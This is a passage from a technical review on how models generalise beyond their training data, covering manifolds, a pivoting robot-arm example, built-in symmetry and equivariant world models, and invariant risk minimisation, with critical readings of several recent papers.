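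| Angle | Right torque | Error of the quadratic | Error with one wave | Error with two waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100° | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 225° | −0.71 | 3.90 | 0.06 | 1.47 |

Both wave models have the circle built in, but only the one-wave model handles the error in its data. At 225°, the two-wave model's torque is 0.77, so the motor pushes the arm the wrong way. The crucial information, that the torque has a single wave, comes from the physics of gravity, not from the shape of the surface.

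Premise 4, that the right decision depends on the structure in the way the design assumes, can fail without any sign in the inputs. Suppose a spring starts to push on the arm at angles past 90°. The training data are unchanged and every new reading still lies exactly on the circle, but the one-wave model gives the wrong torque wherever the spring acts.

Measuring distance from the surface does not detect this. If the system treats the whole circle as its surface, a reading at 200° has distance zero. If it treats only the training quarter as its surface, the same reading is 1.64 metres away and triggers an alarm, but so do most other readings outside that quarter. The designer has to choose between trusting the structure beyond the training data and flagging readings that fall outside that data.

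Readings off the circle violate premise 1. Suppose the camera reports an angle of 30° and a distance of 60 centimetres from the pivot. The right torque is 0.87 if the camera has the wrong scale, and 0.52 if a faulty joint has let the arm slide inwards. Both faults warrant an alarm, but moving the reading to the nearest point on the circle gives the right torque only when the camera is at fault.

This correction can also fail abruptly. It moves a reading 1 centimetre right of the pivot to the nearest point on the circle, at 0°, which gives a torque of 1. It moves a reading 1 centimetre left of the pivot to 180°, which gives −1. Changing the input by 2 centimetres therefore reverses the motor at full strength, contrary to premise 5. The *reach* of a surface is the distance from it within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach equals its radius, so this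 jump occurs at the centre.

### Which surface do the data lie on?

A designer who doesn't know the surface in advance can ask whether one exists. Fefferman and colleagues give an algorithm that tests this with random samples from one distribution. The user chooses a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$ (length, in the case of a curve), a minimum reach $\tau$ and an error $\varepsilon$. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports one of two findings:

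- Some surface within slightly looser limits has a mean squared distance from the data of at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant that depends only on $d$.
- No surface within slightly tighter limits has a mean squared distance of at most $\varepsilon/C$.

Both findings can be true in borderline cases, and either answer then counts as correct.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels or other raw measurements, which is encouraging. But it does grow steeply with the intrinsic dimension. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is of the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$, where

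$$N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right).$$

With $d=18$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $N$ is about $5\times10^{20}$ times $V$. The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, so fewer might be enough. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of samples. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, but the algorithm isn't a practical way to check it for a collection of photographs.

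A positive result wouldn't show the designer where the surface goes beyond the data. Fefferman and colleagues consider only surfaces without edges, so any curve that fits the robot arm's training quarter must be a closed loop. The full circle fits the training readings perfectly, but so does a loop that follows the quarter and then turns back inside the circle.

The data may also lie on more than one surface. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) adopts the view that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one. If the workshop had a second arm, 60 centimetres long, correct readings would fall on two circles. A reading 80 centimetres from the pivot would be halfway between them and match neither arm.

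*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model comes to favour one surface over another. A perfectly trained diffusion model would only reproduce its training examples, but real ones produce new samples. The paper's proposed explanation is that the network learns a smoothed version of the ideal function. That function comes from the logarithm of the data's density, so the smoothing averages logarithms instead of densities.

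Averaging densities and averaging their logarithms give very different results near a surface. Suppose a point on the surface has density 1 and a neighbouring point off it has density $e^{-100}$. The average of the two densities is about 0.5, so ordinary smoothing would spread samples well away from the surface. Averaging the logarithms gives a density of $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, so almost no samples leave the surface. Farghly and colleagues prove that smoothing the logarithm is the same as smoothing along the surface when the surface is flat, and show that it is approximately the same when the surface is curved.

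This is good evidence for the geometric view, since it explains how a generator can fill the gaps between its examples without producing nonsense. But Farghly and colleagues also found that different kinds of smoothing, applied to the same training points, produced samples on different surfaces. They argue that when data are scarce, the aim is to choose a plausible surface, not to recover a single true one. This makes Premise 2, that the model has learned the structure, ambiguous. A model may have learned a surface that fits all the training data but also includes regions where real inputs never occur.

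### Far from the data and just off the surface

Most networks have no surface built in, so their behaviour far from the data depends on their components. A common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A standard network of these units computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so the function bends only finitely many times along any straight line away from the data. After the last bend it has the form $a + bt$, where $t$ is the distance travelled along the line.

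If the robot's network receives the angle as a plain number, its output therefore can't keep repeating every 360°. If it receives the tip's position instead, and a camera fault multiplies both coordinates by a thousand, its output will usually be enormous. A classifier of this type tends to become nearly certain far from its training data, for the reason given earlier about scores and probabilities.

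Other designs avoid this growth. Transformers usually rescale their internal numbers to a standard size before the output layer, which limits their scores. A network may also respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so that its output is close to a constant, perhaps the best single guess for the training data. For the robot arm, that guess would be 0.64, the average torque over the training quarter. This value is moderate, but at 180° it is wrong by 1.64.

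In *Stochastic Embeddings* (2025), Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues report that under random perturbations, the network's internal representations of OOD inputs varied less than those of familiar inputs. A user who took a steady response as a sign of knowledge would be misled. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues find that the local sensitivity of the network's predictions is higher for OOD inputs. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities, but they show that "stable" has to be defined before it can serve as a warning sign.

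A model can also fail on inputs very close to the surface. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model change its answer. Suppose the robot's network receives a picture with 3,072 numbers instead of two coordinates. Pictures of the arm still form a curve because only the angle varies, which leaves 3,071 independent directions off the curve at each point. Training on clean pictures gives the network little information about how to respond to changes in those directions.

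Small changes to an input can matter because their effects can add up. Suppose the network computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 and adding the results. Raising or lowering each number by 0.01 at random typically changes the score by about 0.011, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who instead raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each by 0.01, changes the score by 0.61, about 55 times as much.

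The two altered pictures are equally far from the original, so you can't tell the attack from harmless noise by the size of the change. Moving either picture back to the nearest point on the curve would remove most of the change if the system had an exact description of the curve. In practice, it would need another learned model to represent the curve, and an attacker could look for weaknesses in that model too.

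### A claim of bounded variance

In the July 2026 preprint *Statistically Meaningful Geometry (SMG) Beyond the Euclidean Paradigm*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues make a much stronger claim for geometry. They describe a way of training large models that is supposed to make the models "structurally immune" to hallucination, which they treat as erratic prediction on inputs outside the training data.

The idea starts from the fact that a large network has many internal configurations that produce the same predictions. Cheng and colleagues call changes between such configurations *vertical* and changes that affect the predictions *horizontal*. Their *base manifold* has one point for each distinguishable set of predictions. During training, a geometric filter removes the vertical part of every update. If $p_0$ is the model's prediction before training and $p_t$ its prediction after training for a time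 $t$, their main theorem is that

$$\int_{\text{OOD}} \lVert p_t(x) - p_0(x)\rVert^2\,dx \le K \quad\text{for all } t.$$

They identify $K$ with the diameter of a region of the base manifold, and $K$ doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network.

The theorem limits how far predictions move from where they started, but not how far they are from the truth. A robot controller that never learns and always outputs zero torque satisfies the bound with $K=0$, but it lets a horizontal arm fall. Clipping the motor's commands to between −1 and 1 would also give a bound, without any geometry. The torque error could then never exceed 2, but the motor could still push at full strength in the wrong direction. Such limits are useful because they can prevent extreme actions, but they don't ensure that a decision is correct.

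The proof also leaves the size of the bound unclear. It gets a finite $K$ from the claim that training stays within a compact region (roughly, one of limited extent). Low dimension alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, the straight lines $a + b\theta$ form a two-dimensional family, but their slopes can be as large as you like.

The last step of the proof uses a diameter to bound differences on OOD inputs. The metric behind that diameter weights inputs by how often they occur in training, so inputs absent from training get no weight. If training stays within a compact region, some finite bound should exist, but it could be far larger than the diameter. In the two-wave model of the robot arm, an error of 0.01 in one training reading became an error of 1.47 on the far side of the circle.

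Cheng and colleagues also argue that conventional training makes hallucination inevitable. In their proof, they construct models that fit the training data equally well but differ by an arbitrarily large amount elsewhere. This is a valid version of the two-worlds argument, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one of the extreme models.

The paper has no experiments section and does not test its claim of immunity, which rests on a theorem about a different quantity. Its roadmap leaves future engineers to find an approximation of the filter that is efficient enough for large models. In a companion paper, *Statistically Meaningful Geometry and Gauge Symmetry Breaking* (2026), the environment can deform the horizontal directions over time, so even the distinction that the filter relies on may change.

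### Forecasting failure from familiar data

Geometry has better empirical support as a diagnostic tool. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues ask whether measurements on familiar data can predict which networks will do badly on unfamiliar data. They compare the approach to measuring cholesterol, which helped doctors predict heart disease before they understood how the disease worked.

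The team trained five types of network to classify images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs. They varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the random seed and the optimisation method. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on test images. The main OOD test used CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They froze each network's internal representation, trained a new linear classifier on it to recognise the new classes, and measured that classifier's accuracy.

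The measurements describe the cloud of points that each familiar class forms in the network's last hidden layer. Chou and colleagues call these clouds "object manifolds", though they needn't be smooth surfaces. The central quantity, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the number of random dimensions that keep two or more clouds separable by a linear rule with at least even odds. It breaks down as

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

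where $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ the effective dimension of the clouds and $R$ their effective radius. The effective utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is low when a network has compressed its classes in ways that do little to separate them.

Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility on the familiar classes did worse on the new ones. For the five types of network, Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and OOD accuracy. For accuracy on the training images, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.76. The participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension, also predicted OOD accuracy well.

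This is compatible with the argument that fewer dimensions make learning easier. By the formula, a lower $D$ makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but a representation can discard information that a new task needs. The robot's torque depends only on $x$, so a network could keep $x$ and discard $y$. Readings at 60° and 300° would then look identical, and the network could still choose the right torque but couldn't tell whether the tip is above the pivot. Chou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that low values reflect features too specialised to the original task. However, untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise badly, so the comparison makes sense only between networks with similar accuracy on familiar data.

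The team then tested the idea on 20 public image networks, each available in an older and a newer version. In every pair, the newer version is more accurate on ImageNet, the familiar data. The geometric measures were better for the older version in 14 pairs, better for the newer in one, and inconclusive in the other five. Chou and colleagues then compared the versions on nine other image collections, again with new linear classifiers. They report that the forecast from the geometric measures was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, compared with 37% for a forecast from ImageNet accuracy.

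These percentages don't seem to cover the same comparisons. The 126 cases correspond to 14 networks, whereas 37.22% is what 67 correct forecasts out of 180 would give, which corresponds to all 20. The published results make a fairer comparison possible for the 14 networks:

| Rule for choosing a version | Correct, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older version | 85 (67%) |
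| Higher ImageNet accuracy | about 40 (32%) |

The forecast based on geometry beats the one based on accuracy by even more here than in the reported figures. But most of its success comes from favouring the older versions, and always choosing the older version would have been right almost as often. If the newer versions share changes in their training recipe, the 14 networks provide fewer than 14 independent tests. The geometry forecast did worst on the three vision transformers, where it was right in 12 of 27 comparisons, compared with 80 of 99 for the other networks.

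The geometric result also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues added noise, blur and similar corruptions to the original images, keeping the classes the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance. They say the geometric result doesn't extend to this case. Many deployed systems face this kind of shift, where they must make the same decisions from worse inputs with no chance to train a new classifier first.

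The correlation also does not show that a low dimension causes the failures, because a training setting such as the learning rate could affect both. Researchers would have to change the geometry while holding other influences steady to test for a causal effect, and Chou and colleagues list such interventions as future work.

### Moving along a surface inside a model

Interventions inside a language model provide a different kind of causal evidence. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, examined how Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Which day comes five days after Sunday?" The model's internal representations of the answers formed seven clusters arranged in a circle. Its output probabilities formed the same pattern, because when the model answers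 "Monday", it also gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

The researchers then changed the internal representation directly and recorded the effect on the output. When they moved it along the circle from Monday to Friday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two days, the model gave probability to words that aren't days. On a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of that line is 22% of the radius from the centre, so it isn't close to any day. The midpoint resembles the camera reading near the robot's pivot.

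They also worked backwards from the output, searching for internal changes that would make it follow its own circle. The path they found was similar in shape to the circle in the representation. Goodfire reports similar results for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

Because the researchers set the representation themselves, these experiments show that position on the surface affects what the model does. That is stronger evidence than finding a circle with a probe. The experiments also support the geometric account of interpolation, because intermediate points on the surface gave sensible outputs and points off it did not.

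However, the weekday experiment covers only the seven familiar days, which together fill the whole circle, so it doesn't test parts of a surface that the training data left out. It also starts from a representation that the researchers chose. With an unfamiliar input, the model has to find the right position itself, and if it chose the wrong point on the circle, it would give a fluent answer that names the wrong day.

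## Symmetry built into the model

A symmetry connects the right answers for different inputs, whereas a manifold limits which inputs can occur. With a symmetry, the right answer for one scene also determines the right answer for others, so it is possible to prove something about orientations that never appeared in training.

### A rotated scene

A camera looks straight down at a table where a robot pushes a block. A push to the east moves the block 5 centimetres east. If we turn the whole scene by 90°, including the robot and its push, the push points north and the block moves 5 centimetres north. The predictions of an equivariant model $f$ turn in the same way, so for every rotation $g$ and scene $x$,

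$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

If the output shouldn't change at all, as when the model only has to name the object, the property is called *invariance*.

### Why the error is the same at every rotation

Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, applies this idea to a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions. The work is a single-author preprint with laptop-scale experiments. Its model has an *encoder* $E$, which turns an observation $s$ into a list of numbers, and a *predictor* $f$, which takes those numbers and an action $a$ and predicts the encoding of the next observation $s'$. The proof makes three assumptions:

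- The encoder is equivariant, so $E(gs) = \rho(g)E(s)$, where $\rho(g)$ is the matrix that rotates encodings.
- The predictor is equivariant, so $f(\rho(g)z, ga) = \rho(g)f(z,a)$ for any encoding $z$.
- The matrix $\rho(g)$ is *orthogonal*, meaning that it never changes the length of a vector.

The error measure compares the model with a trivial one that predicts no change:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum \lVert f(E(s),a) - E(s')\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert E(s') - E(s)\rVert^2}.$$

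A perfect model scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. Now rotate every observation and action by $g$.

1. The new prediction is $f(E(gs),ga) = f(\rho(g)E(s),ga) = \rho(g)f(E(s),a)$, which is the old prediction rotated.
2. The new target is $E(gs') = \rho(g)E(s')$, which is the old target rotated.
3. The difference between them is the old difference multiplied by $\rho(g)$, so its length is the same and the numerator doesn't change.
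4. The same reasoning applies to $E(gs') - E(gs)$, so the denominator doesn't change either.

The relative error is therefore the same at every rotation. This result depends on orthogonality. For example, if the prediction misses by $(1,0)$ and the true change is $(0,2)$, the relative error is 1/4, but a transformation that doubled the first coordinate would raise it to 1.

None of these steps depends on the network's weights, so an untrained network has the same property. The steps are algebra, so they would also hold for rotated data that no real scene could produce. The result describes real scenes only if the world has the symmetry too, which is premise 1.

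### Training on a wedge of orientations

Wang trained an equivariant model and an ordinary network on scenes from a 90° wedge of orientations, then tested both on held-out scenes rotated into the rest of the range. The ordinary network had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights and was trained without rotated examples. Each model's score is its error in the worst unfamiliar range of orientations divided by its error in the familiar one. Over five training runs, the equivariant model always scored 1.00, while the ordinary network had a median score of 12.7 in a 2D block-pushing simulator and 17.2 on 3D point clouds.

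The 2D figure is weak evidence because, in the run whose errors the preprint lists, the baseline was already worse than predicting no change on the familiar wedge, with a relative error of 1.14. A fairer 2D comparison gave both networks the simulator's full state. In that comparison, the baseline's error rose about sixteenfold outside the wedge, from 0.017 to 0.27, while the equivariant model's stayed at 0.011.

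Wang repeated the test on 40 episodes from DROID, a collection of recorded robot-arm movements in which the arm mostly points down. Under random 3D rotations, the baseline's error rose 11.4-fold, while the equivariant model's error did not change (a ratio of 1.000). On the original orientations, the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 0.004 and 0.003. The test shows that the guarantee holds on recorded robot data, but Wang rotated only the data, so the test assumes that the physical arm has the symmetry. A real arm that points sideways carries its weight differently and may not respond to a command in the same way.

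The theorem guarantees the ratio of 1.00 whenever the code satisfies the three assumptions, so measuring it checks the implementation but adds no independent evidence for the method. A ratio of 1.3 would have revealed a bug. Wang makes this point and asks readers not to count the preprint's many ratios of 1.00 as separate findings. The baseline's failure is more informative, because the baseline could have succeeded.

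### Constant error can be high

A constant error can still be high. The next table shows relative errors in 3D after the same number of training updates for every model.

| Training examples | Equivariant model, any orientation | Baseline, familiar orientations | Baseline, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the equivariant model's error is twice the baseline's on familiar orientations but about a seventh of the baseline's across all orientations. Its error of 0.43 is just under half the error of predicting no change. According to Wang, equal error across orientations extends the competence a model already has but does not create it.

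The symmetry can also make the familiar task harder to learn. When the 3D objects exerted forces on one another, the baseline's error on familiar orientations was 0.07 and the equivariant model's was 0.30. The standard equivariant layers couldn't represent the kind of multiplication these forces involve, and adding a layer that could represent it removed only part of the difference. Most of the other synthetic worlds were built from the same mathematical components as the equivariant model, and Wang acknowledges that this may make the model's errors look smaller.

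Errors still accumulate over time. In a separate 2D test, the equivariant model's relative error was about 1,900 times as large after sixteen predicted steps as after one, and the increase was the same at every orientation.

### From predictions to decisions

Wang's planner samples many action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. Rotation doesn't change those distances. If the candidate sequences are rotated along with the scene, the planner picks the rotated version of its original action. If the world has the same symmetry, the next state is rotated too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

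An ordinary limit on the motors can break this chain. If each of the command's two components must lie between −1 and 1, the permitted commands form a square. The command $(1,1)$ is allowed, but rotating it by 45° gives $(0, 1.41)$, which is outside the square. A limit on the command's length avoids this problem because it is the same in every direction.

Wang ran each task at a familiar orientation and at unfamiliar ones, then compared the final errors in the object's angle. Brackets show 95% intervals.

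| Test | Equivariant model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, symmetric planner: extra error (48 tasks) | 0.00° | 3.68° (1.49 to 6.02) |
| 2D, planner with the square limit: extra error (48 tasks) | −0.71° (−2.76 to 1.01) | 3.74° (1.46 to 6.05) |
| 3D, symmetric planner: ratio of errors (200 tasks) | 0.996 (0.993 to 1.000) | 1.064 (1.038 to 1.090) |

With the asymmetric planner, the equivariant model did no worse on average, but its error in individual tasks changed by up to 34°. Such changes may not show in an average, but the operator of a single robot would notice them.

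The baseline's disadvantage is much smaller in control than in prediction. Its prediction errors rose more than tenfold, but its control errors rose by 18% in 2D and 6% in 3D. A likely reason is that the planner observes the scene again after each step and can correct earlier mistakes. Wang reports that success rates were low for both models and makes no claim about how often the robot completes its task.

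The environment must also have the symmetry built into the model. In the middle of the simulated table, the block moves in almost exactly the same way at every angle. When it touches a wall, only quarter turns remain symmetries, because the table is square. The exact guarantee therefore fails at the walls, which most people wouldn't call unfamiliar.

A warning signal may not detect this. Wang measured how much an ensemble of predictors disagreed about each scene. Rotating a scene raised the disagreement 6.4-fold in an ordinary ensemble and left it unchanged in an equivariant one. Stretching an object, a change no rotation can produce, raised it about 1.7-fold in the ordinary ensemble and 1.5-fold in the equivariant one. The equivariant ensemble therefore avoids false alarms about harmless rotations, but it also gives no extra warning when a rotated scene behaves differently.

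### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A built-in symmetry can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three cases, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines them for individual inputs. Suppose a digit classifier has to give every picture the same label as a copy rotated 180 degrees.

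- **Correct equivariance:** a half-turned 0 is still a 0. The turned picture can occur in the data, and its label is the same.
- **Incorrect equivariance:** a half-turned 6 is a 9. The turned picture can occur, but its label is different.
- **Extrinsic equivariance:** a half-turned 4 is not a picture that occurs in the data, so no label there conflicts with the symmetry.

Incorrect equivariance forces errors. An invariant classifier must give one label to a whole orbit (an input and all its transformed copies), and the best it can do is choose the most common correct label. If $p$ is the density of inputs, $y^*(z)$ the correct label of $z$, $Gx$ the orbit of $x$, and $F$ a set with one member of each orbit, then

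$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \int_F \Big[\min_y \int_{Gx} p(z)\,\mathbf 1[y^*(z)\neq y]\,dz\Big]dx.$$

Suppose 12% of pictures are 6s and 8% are 9s, the turned 9s look exactly like the 6s, and each shape makes up the same share of the turned 9s as of the 6s. The classifier then gets at least 8% of all pictures wrong, however much data it has. For numerical outputs, the bound depends on how much the right answer varies within an orbit. If a model had to give the pivoting arm from the last section the same torque at every angle, the best choice would be the average of the right torques, which is 0 over a full circle, and the mean squared error would be 0.5.

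Wang, Park and colleagues tested built-in rotation symmetry with pairs of pictures of three ducks. A network had to identify which of eight rotations separated the two pictures. In one version, the researchers reversed the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which made the built-in symmetry false. Two of the eight rotations, 0° and 180°, are their own reverses, so an equivariant network could still get those right. On the other six it could be right at most half the time, so its accuracy could not exceed $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$. The equivariant network reached that limit, and an ordinary network did better. In the versions where the symmetry was extrinsic, the equivariant network did better, especially with little data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues later showed that extrinsic equivariance can also do harm.

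Their theorem assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. In that case, an ordinary held-out test would expose a false symmetry through the errors it forces. Under a shift, the test may not expose it. If the training data contain 6s but no 9s, the half turn is extrinsic for the 6s, and the classifier can label every 6 correctly. At a new site where 9s occur, it has to label them as 6s. The extrinsic symmetry has become an incorrect one, and as in the two-worlds argument, we can't tell from the training data whether this will happen.

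A false symmetry may affect a system's confidence as well as its answers. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) generalises the error bounds to calibration, which matters for any system that decides when to abstain.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Many real symmetries hold only roughly. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) lists partial observability and boundary effects among the causes. The walls of the simulated table create a boundary effect. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) studies another mismatch, in which some orientations are more common than others. An ordinary network can then use orientation as a clue, but an invariant one can't.

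Wang broke the symmetry of the 3D world by squeezing the objects along one fixed axis, testing five strengths (including none) with five training set sizes. Across all orientations, the equivariant model had the lower error in 24 of the 25 combinations, and the other was close to a tie. No single difference was statistically significant, because five runs per combination were too few. With 512 examples, the equivariant model's error rose from 0.44 with no squeeze to 0.84 with the strongest, while the baseline's fell from 2.25 to 0.94 because the squeeze acted the same way at every orientation and was easy to learn. At the strongest squeeze, neither model was much better than predicting no change.

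*Certified World Models* (2026), a companion paper, found a point where the built-in symmetry stopped helping. Its world is like a ball rolling in a bowl. When the bowl was perfectly round, the equivariant model's error outside the training wedge was 68 to 320 times lower than the baseline's. As the bowl became less round, the equivariant model's error rose smoothly. Once the measured departure from symmetry passed a threshold between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the run, the baseline was better. This is evidence of gradual degradation when an assumption starts to fail. To rely on it, a designer would have to know how asymmetric the new environment is, which may require data from the orientations that training left out.

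Designers can also build in a symmetry loosely. To measure the looseness of a linear layer, *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) divides its departure from exact symmetry by the sizes of its weights and input, so that rescaling either one doesn't change the result. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) feeds the network an extra input $p_0$ that breaks the symmetry, multiplied by an adjustable number $\lambda$. If the network has $L$ layers and each can magnify a difference at most $M$ times, its departure from exact symmetry is less than

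$$2\lambda M^L \lVert p_0\rVert.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\lVert p_0\rVert = 1$ and $M = 1$, the limit is 0.02 at any depth. With $M = 2$ and twelve layers, it is about 82, which is unlikely to be useful. The bound limits the model's departure from perfect symmetry, not its error. In Wang's tests of a different soft method, loosening the symmetry helped the model fit a world that breaks the symmetry but made it worse at unfamiliar orientations.

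### Rotated copies of the training data

Data augmentation with rotated copies is an alternative to changing the architecture. In another set of tests, Wang found that training on copies at all orientations reduced an ordinary network's error ratio from 67 to 1.06 in 2D, and from 951 to 1.46 in 3D. Its outputs still departed from exact symmetry by 5% to 8%. When the copies covered only half the circle, the 2D ratio was about 30. Sixteen times as many scenes and a much larger network didn't make up for the missing orientations, and the ratio rose to 49.

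In closed-loop control, the network trained with augmentation had errors at unfamiliar orientations that were 1.071 times its errors at familiar ones (95% interval 1.008 to 1.119). The ratio was 1.40 without augmentation and 1.000 for the equivariant model. Wang emphasises that augmentation never makes a network's symmetry exact. But as the augmented training set grew, the ordinary network's prediction error across all orientations fell below the equivariant model's. Most users would prefer the lower error, even if it varies slightly with orientation.

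Another option is to rotate the input at test time and average the predictions. Here the results seem to conflict. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that a network trained with augmentation and averaged in this way matched an equivariant model exactly at every sample size. Wang averaged over 60 rotations and still had a ratio of 1.16, at about 85 times the computing cost. The difference probably lies in the type of symmetry. For a finite group $G$, the average

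$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx)$$

is exactly invariant, because rotating $x$ only changes the order of the terms. Rotations in three dimensions form a continuous group, so any finite average leaves gaps.

Wang had more success with turning each object to a standard orientation, predicting, and turning the prediction back. This took a normal amount of computation and was as exact as the equivariant model, except near shapes with no clear standard orientation, such as one with two equally long axes.

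### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Some developers of large models have stopped building symmetry in. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model that dropped the equivariant architecture of AlphaFold2. The paper attributes the trend to the finding that, on generative tasks with a lot of data, augmentation performs about as well, is simpler and takes fewer resources. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) connects the debate to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with more computing power eventually outperform built-in knowledge. The tutorial calls for more side-by-side comparisons.

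In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how rigid objects move and collide. With enough passes through the data, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. But at every amount of training computation they tested, over a thousandfold range, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss. Going by its own trend, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The equivariant transformer's advantage is smaller in practice, because the study measured computation in arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

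Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. In their fits, loss falls in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $\gamma$ was 0.142 for a network without rotation symmetry and 0.403 for the one with the richest equivariant representation. Halving the loss therefore takes about 130 times as much computation for the first network and about 6 times for the second. Neither a training penalty for breaking the symmetry nor averaging over rotated inputs improved the exponent of the network without built-in symmetry. The networks differ in other ways too, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap, but a richer representation also improved the exponent within a single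 type of network.

Both scaling studies are good evidence that symmetry can make learning more efficient. They are weaker evidence of reliability on unfamiliar inputs, because they measured loss on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. A better scaling exponent on familiar molecules doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for molecules that contain a new element, since no rotation turns one element into another.

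## Causal and compositional structure

A designer who builds in a symmetry has to know in advance which changes to an input should not affect the decision. Causal methods try to learn this from data by comparing examples collected under different conditions.

### Cows, camels and grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photos show green pastures and most of the camel photos show deserts, so the classifier learns to label green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The link between cows and grass is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that we don't expect to hold elsewhere.

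The causal argument is that a new place can change the background freely, but the process that produces the answer from its causes stays the same. A predictor that uses only those causes should therefore survive the change. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues has a cause $X_1$, an answer $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

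If $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best linear prediction from both variables puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect, and its mean squared error is 0.91. If a broken sensor then reports $X_2$ as one million, the prediction jumps to about 909,000, although $Y$ has not changed. The causal predictor, which outputs $X_1$, has an error of 10 before and after the fault. It is stable because it ignores $X_2$, but this also makes its error eleven times larger under familiar conditions. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in an example where a non-causal model had the lower error on familiar data and the higher error on shifted data.

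According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the answer. The worst case is taken over all environments that leave the average answer, given its causes, unchanged and keep the noise within a limit. The first condition excludes concept shift by assumption. The result also suits some problems badly, such as diagnosis from X-rays, where the tumour causes the shadow on the image and a system that used only the causes of the tumour would have to ignore the X-ray.

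### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data sorted into *environments*, such as countries or hospitals, but not a causal graph. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the background matches the animal (green for cows, sandy for camels) in 80% of photos from one country and 90% from another. A photo with a green background then has an 80% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second, so no single rule for predicting that probability from the background is best in both. A rule based on the animal's shape can be best in both if shape is equally informative in each country.

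IRM therefore looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input that allows one classifier $w$ to be the best possible classifier in every training environment at once. Among the pairs that satisfy this condition, it picks the one with the lowest total error:

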